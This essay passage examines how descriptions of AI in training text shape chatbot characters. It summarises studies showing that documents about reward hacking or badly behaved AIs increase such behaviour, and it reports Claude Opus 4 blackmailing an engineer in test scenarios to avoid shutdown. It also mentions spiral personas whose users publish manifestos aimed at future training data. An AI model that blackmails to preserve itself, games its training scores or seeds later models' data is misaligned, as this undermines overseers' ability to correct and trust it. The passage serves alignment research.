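Many spiral personas expressed the goal of influencing later models. Lopez found that their users often published manifestos with the stated aim of getting Spiralism into future training data, and recommended that companies remove such text. Researchers can change the training data to test whether such text, or the press coverage of Sydney, shapes a model's character.

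Hu and colleagues at Anthropic generated documents about Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work (*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). The documents discussed this behavior but didn't demonstrate it. Further training on them made a model more likely to reward hack, while training on documents claiming that Claude doesn't reward hack made it less likely. Ordinary post-training then removed the most serious behavior, though small effects sometimes remained.

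In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues varied the amount of text about AI behavior used in the first phase of training models with 6.9 billion weights. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs made the models choose harmful actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered the rate from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

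Descriptions of AI in training text can therefore change which characters a chatbot is likely to take on. A steady supply of posts about awakened chatbots might make a mystical character more likely, but neither experiment tested this, and the researchers added far more text on their subject than a few thousand Reddit accounts would contribute. The direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral posts and one without, then ask both neutral questions about themselves over a long conversation.

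### Training a character on purpose

Anthropic has a similar explanation for a failure in its own models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now thinks the model learned this mostly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The newsletter item *How Anthropic aligns its models* adds that post-training hadn't rewarded the behavior, but had consisted of ordinary chats and didn't cover situations in which the model uses tools on its own.

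On this account, the Assistant persona was weakest in situations its training examples didn't cover, and there the model acted like a familiar character from fiction. A month-long conversation about a chatbot's soul may be just as unlike the post-training examples. If so, a weak Assistant persona and stories about machines could together produce an improbable character, although Anthropic tested models on workplace dilemmas, not long chats.

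In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to strengthen the character. Training directly on situations like the test improved the test score, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits of the model's behavior. Teaching the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas worked much better, even though the AI itself faced no dilemma in those examples. Documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

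Training worked much better when it included the reasons for good behavior. According to the summary in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good replies lowered the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, while training on the same replies with ethical reasoning added lowered it to 3 percent. About 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

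These results suggest that training can give a model a character that holds in unfamiliar situations, but this seems far from guaranteed. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Long conversations may fall outside those contexts, so a chatbot's character could be stable in the short exchanges its training covers but much weaker after 200 messages about awakening.
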